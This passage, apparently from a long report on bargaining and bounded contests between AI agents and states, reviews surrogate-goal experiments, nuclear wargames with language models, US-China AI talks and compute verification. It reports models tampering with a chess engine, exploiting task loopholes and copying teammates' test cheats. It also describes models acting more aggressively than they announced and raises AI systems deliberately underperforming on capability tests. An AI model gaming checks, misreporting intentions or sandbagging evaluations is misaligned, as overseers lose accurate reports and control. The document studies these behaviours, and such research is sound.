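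DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that a cautious rival might impose. *Participation independence* requires an agent to demand the same amount whether or not its rival joins the arrangement. *Foreknowledge independence* is stricter and requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the rival would not join. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that a clash would mean real war. It meets the first condition but fails the second.

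It is unclear which condition rivals would insist on. The stricter one seems closer to what a rival should care about, since the extra 10% comes from the rival's own willingness to make conflict safe. But nobody can observe what an agent would have demanded without the arrangement. Adopting a surrogate goal before any other bargaining commitments might help, because whoever sets the demands would then already care about losing the surrogate.

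### Which improvement, and compared with what?

Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the Seaway Dispute, a different token game could add 2 points to each of the first country's payoffs and leave the second country's unchanged. Lotteries could deliver these payoffs too, and neither country would do worse than by default. The first country would probably prefer this version, especially if it expected to win, while the second would prefer a version that added the 2 points to its own payoffs instead. If each insists on its own version, they return to the original dispute.

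Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how common such disagreements were in their random games, counting only games in which both players could gain and valuing each improvement by its average gain. With plain token games, the players wanted different improvements in about 39% of cases. The figure was 63% when payments were possible and only 3% with instructions to representatives of the kind used in Aliceland. Payments create more opportunities to gain but also more to disagree about. These disagreements should be less dangerous than the original one when every available improvement removes the worst outcome, because even the less favoured player then has a lot to lose by refusing.

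Oesterheld raises a further difficulty he calls the "justification gap". An SPI is better than the default, but the players could also choose something that is neither the default nor the SPI. Aliceland could order its commission to demand the desert with an army whatever happens. If Bobbesia's commission saw the order in time, it would do better to yield and get 0 than to fight and get −3, and Aliceland would get 2. A parliament that expected this to work would have no reason to sign an agreement that only improves on the default. DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap with changes that improve on *any* strategy the agents might have chosen, as the renegotiation programs are meant to do. An agent that had locked in an extreme demand could then still add a fallback. This reply depends on the demanding conditions above.

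### Single combat and counting coup as precedents

DiGiovanni plans to present single combat and counting coup to AI companies as historical precedents for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Neither is a close match, and DiGiovanni also plans to point out the important differences.

A duel between champions spares the two armies, but it is safe in the required sense only if each side gets at least what it would have got from a war. One man's strength is a poor guide to his army's, so a side with the stronger army but an ordinary champion could lose by agreeing to a duel. The Spartans and Argives also could not agree who had won their contest, whereas a simulated war would at least produce a definite result.

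Counting coup is a more distant parallel. It brought Plains warriors honour, but nobody had promised to give up land or horses to the side with more coups. It shows that fighters can value a harmless achievement highly, as athletes do.

English trial by battle over land is a better precedent, though the agenda does not mention it. The litigants could judge each other's champions before the fight, and many litigants settled. The sheriff delivered the land to the winner.

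### When the loser can still fight

A simulated war leaves the loser's real army intact. If nothing enforces the loser's promise to accept the result, the limit from the bargaining models applies, and a lottery can safely transfer no more of the prize than a war would destroy.

An accurate simulation, like any contest that reveals strength, could settle a larger stake than a lottery could. But the simulation needs honest information about weapons and plans, and a side that reveals a planned surprise attack can no longer use it. Japan, for example, would hardly have entered its plan for the 1904 surprise attack on Russia into a simulator that Russia could inspect.

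When the stakes are larger, something has to bind the loser to the result. Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs rely on commitments that a rival can check beforehand. If the check is reliable, there is no need to punish cheating, because the agent cannot cheat. But the rival has to know that the program it read is the one that will run, and that no human owner can replace it after a defeat. The rival may also have to understand how the agent makes decisions, which is much harder than reading a short program. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that this seems impossible when the decisions are made in people's heads.

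Token games need only commitments that others can check afterwards. Anyone can see what was written on the papers, the result of the lottery and whether the countries kept their promises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld expect courts or the fear of a bad reputation to enforce such promises. In one of their examples, a lawyer promises in front of friends not to hide loopholes in a contract. The other party no longer has to insist on a simple, inflexible contract, and every possible result of the negotiation is worth 1 point more to each of them.

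The Seaway Dispute would need a much stronger penalty. Suppose the lottery requires the first country to claim the full seaway with its navy and the second merely to announce a full claim, which gives them 8 and −1. The second country could break its promise and announce a claim to the disputed part alone, which would give it 10. Even the first country could gain 2 points by cheating in the same way. To deter both countries from cheating, the penalty for breaking a promise would have to exceed 11 points, over twice the difference between winning and losing the original dispute. Countries that feared for their reputations that much might have been able to settle the dispute without a token game.

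Some stakes can be put beyond the loser's control before the contest starts. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out a transaction once certain conditions are met. Two trading agents could deposit money in a smart contract that pays the winner of a simulated dispute. Neither agent could take the money back after losing, so the winner would not have to trust the loser to pay. A country cannot deposit a seaway this way, because its navy could still sail there after the country lost the contest.

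## Experiments with AI agents: threats, crises and cheating

A surrogate goal protects its owner only if the agent reacts to a threat against something worthless exactly as it would react to a real threat. Theorists can assume this, but engineers have to make a language model react this way, and the human text it learned from probably contains few such threats.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give agents the surrogate goal of preventing other people from burning their own money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spend a certain sum on spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an entry in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same sum instead. An agent acting for the owner should give in equally often in both versions.

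### Making a model care about burnt money

The simplest of the four methods was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples that paired threats to burn money with responses suited to ordinary threats.

The third method used scaffolding, which is ordinary code that prompts a model in several separate steps. The model first had to decide whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model had to rewrite that threat as the corresponding ordinary threat and then respond to the rewritten version. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

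Oesterheld and colleagues tested the methods on 101 scenarios and collected 20 answers to each. A model that originally gave in to the threat of rumours in 8 of its 20 answers should also give in to the threat of burning money in about 8. Fine-tuning came closest to this, scaffolding was a close second, and the simple prompt was much worse.

A model might also start protecting money when nobody is making a threat, for example by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers checked for this with 1,216 more scenarios. The table gives their rough estimates of how much each method changed the probability that a model would act to save the money.

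| Method | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | 1 to 5 |
| Simple prompt, model reasons before answering | A little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Simple prompt, model answers at once | More than 10 |

The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. Scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect on such scores.

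Scaffolding did best overall because it kept the surrogate goal out of the final decision. A model that knows the threat is only to burn money might refuse more readily, since no real harm would follow, but in the third step the model saw only an ordinary threat. When the first step found no surrogate threat, the original question went through unchanged, so the side effects were small. The method can still fail in the first two steps. GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

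These models were already old when the paper appeared, and the researchers had partly shaped their "ordinary" behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. So the researchers wrote longer instructions to get behaviour varied enough to be worth copying.

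More importantly, nobody played the blackmailer, who would have to prefer the harmless threat and believe that the agent would take it seriously. Scaffolding may have an advantage here, because a rival can read three prompts more easily than interpret a trained model. The rival would still need proof that the owner was using those prompts.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have let models threaten each other. Studies from 2024 found that language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes one study in which most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling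 329 turns.

On each turn, both players chose at the same time from thirty actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could lie. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident, and notified only that player.

The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

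| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

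Only Gemini ever chose all-out war, and it did so once. Both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents, in which the program raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. The online critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's totals still count them as the model's behaviour. This objection is fair for the last column but barely affects the others. Claude never chose all-out war, but it used tactical weapons more often than either of the other models. In Schelling's terms, the models seldom crossed the line into all-out war, but governments since 1945 have kept to a much lower line, the first use of a nuclear weapon.

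Announcements were poor predictors of when a model would break a limit. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range it acted more aggressively than it had announced 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall. Threats also did little to restrain opponents, since a player de-escalated after only a quarter of its rival's nuclear-level actions.

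GPT-5.2 played very differently when it knew there was a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them every time and won six of eight games. This fits the bargaining models' predictions for a last round that everyone knows about. But the games with deadlines also had different crisis stories, which may account for part of the change.

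In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 7% of choices. For a bounded contest, this is more worrying than the nuclear strikes, because a loser that will not give anything up cannot honour the result. But the models had little reason to concede, since every game ended with a winner and conceding moved a player closer to losing.

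### How much depended on the game

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, came closest to repeating Payne's experiment. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The crisis ended without war, and did so again when League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When they then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

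League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the objectives in a game rather than the models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on training texts, which contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that they cannot separate the two explanations. Both could be true, since an order to win may bring out whatever a model has learned about winning.

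Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far less nuclear use in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models single questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. None recommended an actual strike more than 1.9% of the time.

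Part of the difference from Payne's result arises because a small chance per turn adds up over a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If two players each had a 1.9% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, at least one of them would do so in about 46% of games (1 − 0.981³²). That is still only half of Payne's figure. His players also faced opponents who escalated, which gave them a reason to go further.

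Jensen and colleagues also found that when a model was asked the same crisis question five times, with the options in a different order each time, it gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. A model can be fairly consistent and still have a rate this low. If it chose its most common answer to each question 85% of the time, it would give that answer all five times for about 44% of questions (0.85⁵).

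Changes in wording are a more serious problem. For three of the eight models, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers. Jensen and colleagues also describe an experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

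### Winning by changing the game

The rules of these games at least permitted nuclear weapons, but agents sometimes also break the rules of a contest. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a strong chess program. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, often tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay their opponent. Older models did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

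Models also exploit loopholes outside chess. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight other tasks, each with a loophole. One task was to record a company's sales when valid sales fell short of the quota, and another was to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. Every leading model they tested exploited loopholes in most of the tasks. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models did so least.

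They also compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it that developers had given extra training in reasoning. The extra training raised the rate of cheating by 32% to 170%. Forbidding a particular trick lowered the rate considerably, but not to zero.

### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other cheat. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault.

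Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents who read that sentence while working alone, 30 cheated.

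Punishing a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. The record seems to have given agents a working example of how to cheat as well as a sign that cheating was allowed, and a rejection removes only the sign.

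Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But in the networks that worked on a second problem, no agent copied the cheat, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

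Models also differ in how they respond to an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. Other Claude models may not do the same, since Vaid cites another study in which the slightly older Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### What a contest between agents would need

Every contest with a loser leaves someone unable to win honestly, so Vaid's task is a relevant test even though it may seem unfair that no honest agent could pass it. The models that tampered with the chess game faced an opponent they could hardly beat, and an agent about to lose a simulated war over its owner's money would have no better chance of winning honestly.

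The main risk in earlier contests was that other people would interfere. Sparta and Argos sent their armies home, and English judges threatened spectators who helped a champion. Software agents may be able to tamper with the contest itself. If two agents settle a dispute by lottery, the program that draws the result and the record of what each side promised should be on a machine that neither the agents nor their owners can alter.

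A referee that applies a flawed test mechanically is dangerous, because the next contestant learns from its approval what works. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The results on warnings suggest that objections should also come before the ruling rather than on appeal. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record helps.

Vaid's agents were teammates, and rivals might be more likely to report cheating. A teammate loses nothing when another agent cheats, but a rival could lose the prize, so it has good reason to inspect the other side's moves and complain at once. It also has reason to make false complaints, which a referee would have to sort out. If both sides cheat in ways that suit them, neither may complain.

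### Agents with nothing to lose

The AI agents in these experiments lost nothing, while the students who gave up a coin toss in the laboratory lost about 25 cents. No model had money to lose or a state that would still be in ruins the next day, and none faced the same rival in a later game. The value of future dealings, the main reason for a loser to comply without enforcement, was therefore almost absent.

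The agents also had short memories. Those that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, at 70% compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An agent that remembered years of dealings might carry bad habits from one contest to the next, or it might cheat less to protect its reputation. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

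Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames with language models can expose failures but cannot establish that a model is safe to rely on. One agent that rewrites the board shows that a contest needs a better boundary. Even a hundred agents that play fairly with nothing at stake are weak evidence of how the next one will behave, since it may have a great deal to lose.

Sensitivity to framing is a weakness in token games and simulated wars, because agents have to play them as they would the real thing. A deadline, an instruction to win or a single sentence about acceptance changed what models did, so the word "simulated" might change it too. Before relying on an agreement to settle a conflict this way, a rival could ask to see the agent's choices in the simulated and real versions, collected separately and in large numbers, as Oesterheld and colleagues did with threats. The agent would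 have to be unable to tell that it was being tested.

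## AI developers and governments: present conduct and proposed limits

Unlike the agents in those experiments, the companies that build them have a lot to lose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, a record according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. These companies also compete in public contests, where losing does them very little harm.

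### Public contests between models

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The organisers had reportedly asked companies to wait a week before announcing results, so as not to overshadow the students. OpenAI announced its score on the day of the closing ceremony and said an organiser had asked it only to wait for the ceremony.

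The next month Kaggle, a competition platform owned by Google, opened its Game Arena with a chess knockout between eight language models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, excused the loss by saying the company had spent almost no effort on chess, much as the Soviet Union denied that it had raced to the Moon.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, offers money for programs that solve visual puzzles most people find easy. It pays only teams that publish their methods and keep within a limit on computing. OpenAI met neither condition with its o3 model, but in December 2024 it announced o3 on a broadcast with ARC Prize's president, who gave the model's scores. o3 solved 76% of the puzzles within the organisers' spending limit and 88% with about 172 times as much computing.

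Some evidence suggests that contests redirect effort. ARC Prize's rules reward cheap, open methods, so some researchers work on those instead of on larger models. Rivals can also learn something about each other's strength from public scores. But a contest replaces part of the race only if a company does less elsewhere because of it, and no developer is known to have given up a training run or a chip order after losing one. The timing of the announcements suggests that companies use the contests mainly as advertising. The contests may even speed up the race slightly by giving researchers a clear target, though companies spend so much more on other work that any effect is hard to detect.

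### Limits that developers set themselves

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

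OpenAI has never announced that any rival meets this condition, and it was still releasing competing models in November 2026. Anthropic, at least, was a plausible candidate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI "at its own game". But OpenAI decides for itself which projects are safety-conscious and how close they are, and two companies a few months apart can each claim that the other should assist it. Keeping the promise would also mean giving up the whole prize, which is more than the bargaining models predict a loser would concede when nobody can compel it.

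Anthropic set itself a smaller limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long hoped that companies would compete on safety in a "race to the top". In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was no longer enough and that the industry had to slow the growth of AI capabilities. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model.

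Anthropic delayed its next Claude model to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and that it wants other companies to delay too.

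Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Both claims can be right, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead during the delay, while its own smaller experiments and its rivals' training would probably keep dangerous capabilities from being postponed by anything close to six weeks.

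Rivals have mostly offered agreement in principle. Karpf reports that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both responded favourably to the September essay. OpenAI said in a statement that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes OpenAI as wanting to pace development. A company can say this without giving anything up as long as it expects pacing to start later or a law to bind its competitors as well.

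Amodei wants a law under which governments would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Ortutay reports that he rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already require American companies to slow down with little preparation. It would go much further than Amodei. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it has proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040.

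The US government could enforce limits on American companies, as the sheriff enforced judgments on English litigants, so no company would have to trust the others to comply. It has no such power over companies in China.

### Why the prize is hard to limit

A company that builds the best AI model can sell it to buy more chips and use it to write code and run experiments for the next one, whereas winning a football match does not make a country's army stronger. In the bargaining models, a deal can fail when winning greatly improves the winner's chances in a later fight, because the loser does better by fighting at once.

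Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, give some idea of how quickly a lead could matter. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If two developers both improve at that rate and one is *m* months ahead, its models can complete tasks 2^(m/3.6) times as long as the other's at the same success rate.

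| Lead | Leader's task length, compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

Amodei's essay puts American companies rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a lead of that size would correspond to tasks three to ten times as long. These ratios stay constant if both sides improve equally fast. But if a developer with a six-month lead used its better model to shorten its doubling time to 3 months while its rival's stayed at 3.6, after a year its models could complete tasks about five times as long as the rival's could.

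Task length does not measure power, however. METR's tasks are largely about software, and a model that can work three times as long does not bring three times the profit or three times the chance of winning a war. A bargaining model requires an estimate of how much a lead changes the odds in a conflict, and benchmarks do not provide one. The same six-month lead might hardly matter to an army but be decisive in a cyberattack. This uncertainty is dangerous because two governments can look at the same scores and reach opposite conclusions about which of them would win.

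### Bargaining between people and AI systems

The rivals might one day include the AI systems themselves. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat. If the systems were much stronger, they could defeat us with almost no loss to themselves, so the bargaining range would disappear and they would have little reason to bargain.

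Between these extremes, both sides should prefer a deal to a war, but Goldstein gives three reasons why they might not reach one. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and the two sides might analyse the same evidence differently, so they could disagree about who would win. AI systems could also gain power suddenly, which would make an earlier bargain worthless. Finally, the two sides might lack focal points for limiting a war. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but AI systems may not have any cities or civilians to spare.

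Goldstein argues that AI systems could wage war even though they have no government, because they could organise themselves, for instance by voting online and pooling digital money, and would not need a state. Most modern wars are civil wars, and loosely coordinated guerrillas have fought many of them.

Goldstein's argument about focal points seems too pessimistic. The limits in the Korean War held even though the two sides had different places to protect. Animals can use a difference between them, such as who arrived first, to decide who gives way. Both sides need to be able to recognise the line, and a rule against an AI system copying itself to unauthorised computers might be clear enough. It is harder to find a threat that would make either side keep to it.

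Goldstein proposes reducing the danger of war by measuring AI capabilities better and capping how much they improve. Measurement would correct honest mistakes about who is stronger. But it could also show people that AI systems were about to overtake them, giving them a reason to attack while they still could. A system that expected this would have a reason to do badly on the tests on purpose.

To test the second proposal with the figures used earlier, suppose people and AI systems start with equal chances of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. In that model, a single jump of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chances rules out any peaceful division. If AI systems were going to gain 40 points, a cap could spread the change over four steps of 10, and the two sides could strike a new bargain after each. But by the end, the AI systems would have a 90% chance of winning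 a war, and people could expect to keep only 8% to 28% of the prize. A cap on the size of each jump therefore helps to keep the peace, but to protect people's share it would also have to limit the total gain.

Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems territory or letting them take part in democratic institutions. Territory would make them more like people and so supply some of the missing focal points. Either step might also make conflict less dangerous, because animals fight most dangerously when a loser has no future, and these systems would have something to lose. But either would also give a possible enemy more resources, so both are much riskier than testing models or slowing them down.

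### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also cap each other's AI development by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's project before it reached superintelligence, for fear that the rival might use the technology to dominate them or lose control of it, and that a state expecting sabotage would not make the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

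The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and rise to physical attacks on data centres. To keep it limited, the paper recommends that states make the possible steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far from cities. If both sides kept to those steps, sabotage would be a bounded contest, though neither side would have agreed to take part.

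Critics doubt that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is comparable to nuclear deterrence. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND question whether states could rely on sabotage to stop a rival's project. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a rival from acquiring a capability, which may happen unnoticed inside a building. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold warns that states might strike too early or too late because they cannot see how close a rival is to superintelligence.

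Suppose a state would lose 40 points if its rival's AI project succeeded, and would lose 10 by launching an attack that is certain to work. It should attack whenever it thinks the chance that the project is about to succeed is above 25%. Such a state could bomb a data centre while believing that the project was probably harmless. If attacks work only half the time, the threshold rises to 50%, but the rival then has more reason to risk being attacked and to hide copies of its work elsewhere.

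Defenders of MAIM can fairly answer that deterrence has never required perfect knowledge, and that states will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a written doctrine. If so, clear warnings could reduce the danger. Iran's nuclear programme is a discouraging precedent, however, since a much larger war began eight months after the American bombing of June 2025. Unlike Iran, China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

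### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but not yet to limit it. They decided on new talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the first meeting took place in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that during President Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

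US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The arrangement includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

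Even the reporting channel lacked basic rules. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, the two sides still had to decide what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if a side fails to report one. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that month's round as scheduled.

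Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The principle resembles one that Xi and President Biden accepted in 2024 for the use of nuclear weapons. The limit is clear, but compliance is harder to observe than it was for Indian and Chinese soldiers, who could hear whether anybody had fired a gun. No outsider can tell whether an officer studied an AI system's recommendation or merely pressed a button to approve it.

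The United States and China were still competing over the means of building AI. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes about chips and export controls remained unresolved at Shenzhen. In the same week, the American government extended its restrictions to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December.

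### Checking a limit on computing

If governments agreed to a limit, computing power would be the easiest to measure. Large models need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which use a great deal of electricity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement under which a group of countries, led by the American and Chinese governments, would limit the size of training runs and some dangerous research. Verification is central to their plan because the parties would not trust each other.

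Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁵ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training might use 40% of that capacity. Ten thousand of these chips would reach the limit in about a month, and a thousand would take about ten months. Inspectors would therefore have to find fairly small data centres, or at least track where the chips went after leaving the factory.

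Inspectors would also have to know what declared chips were doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that chips could occasionally record a snapshot of the model in training. The developer would keep a training log, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check the log against the snapshots. This could reveal an undeclared run without repeating all of the training.

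*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Overlapping checks are useful because a cheater has to defeat all of them. But the paper found that most of the necessary technology had yet to be built or tested against determined attackers. The US-China talks have not produced a limit to verify, so governments have had little occasion to try these methods on each other.

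A limit on computing would also weaken over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match this year's largest permitted model next year with about a third of the computing. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and the parties could argue over each reduction.

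### Three illustrative designs

The following designs are hypothetical, and their numbers are invented. They apply the earlier findings to developers that want to keep competing within limits.

Two AI developers could have their models compete for shares of a common computing pool. If each developer owns 100 units of computing and puts 25 into the pool for a year, the winner would get 30 of the 50 pooled units and the loser 20. The winner could then use 105 units that year, and the loser 95.

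If computing is the whole prize and an unrestricted race would waste 5% of it, the loser would expect 95 from racing, so it would be barely willing to comply. If the winner took the entire pool, the loser would have only 75 and would comply only if a race wasted at least a quarter of the prize. Developers may not expect to lose that much, because other people would bear much of the damage from a reckless race. A law that made companies pay for the harm would therefore increase the stake they could safely contest.

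Returning the chips each year would keep the winner from accumulating them, but the winner would still own the models it had trained. If more computing also helped it win the next contest, a small advantage could grow. A lottery would avoid this, though the rivals would learn nothing about their strength from it. The contest would have to run on machines that neither developer controlled, because some models readily tamper with games. Inspectors would also have to look for chips outside the pool, since a developer that hid 10 units could cancel the whole difference between winning and losing.

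The design also doesn't slow the race, since the two companies still use all 200 units between them. If they agreed to leave some chips idle, a third developer would catch up.

Two developers that agree to limit training could have an arbitration panel rule on accusations of cheating. If one had gained three months by cheating, the panel could order it to stop training for three months. This would keep the penalty proportionate to the offence, much as the Geneva arbitrators limited what was at stake in the *Alabama* case by excluding the cost of the wider war.

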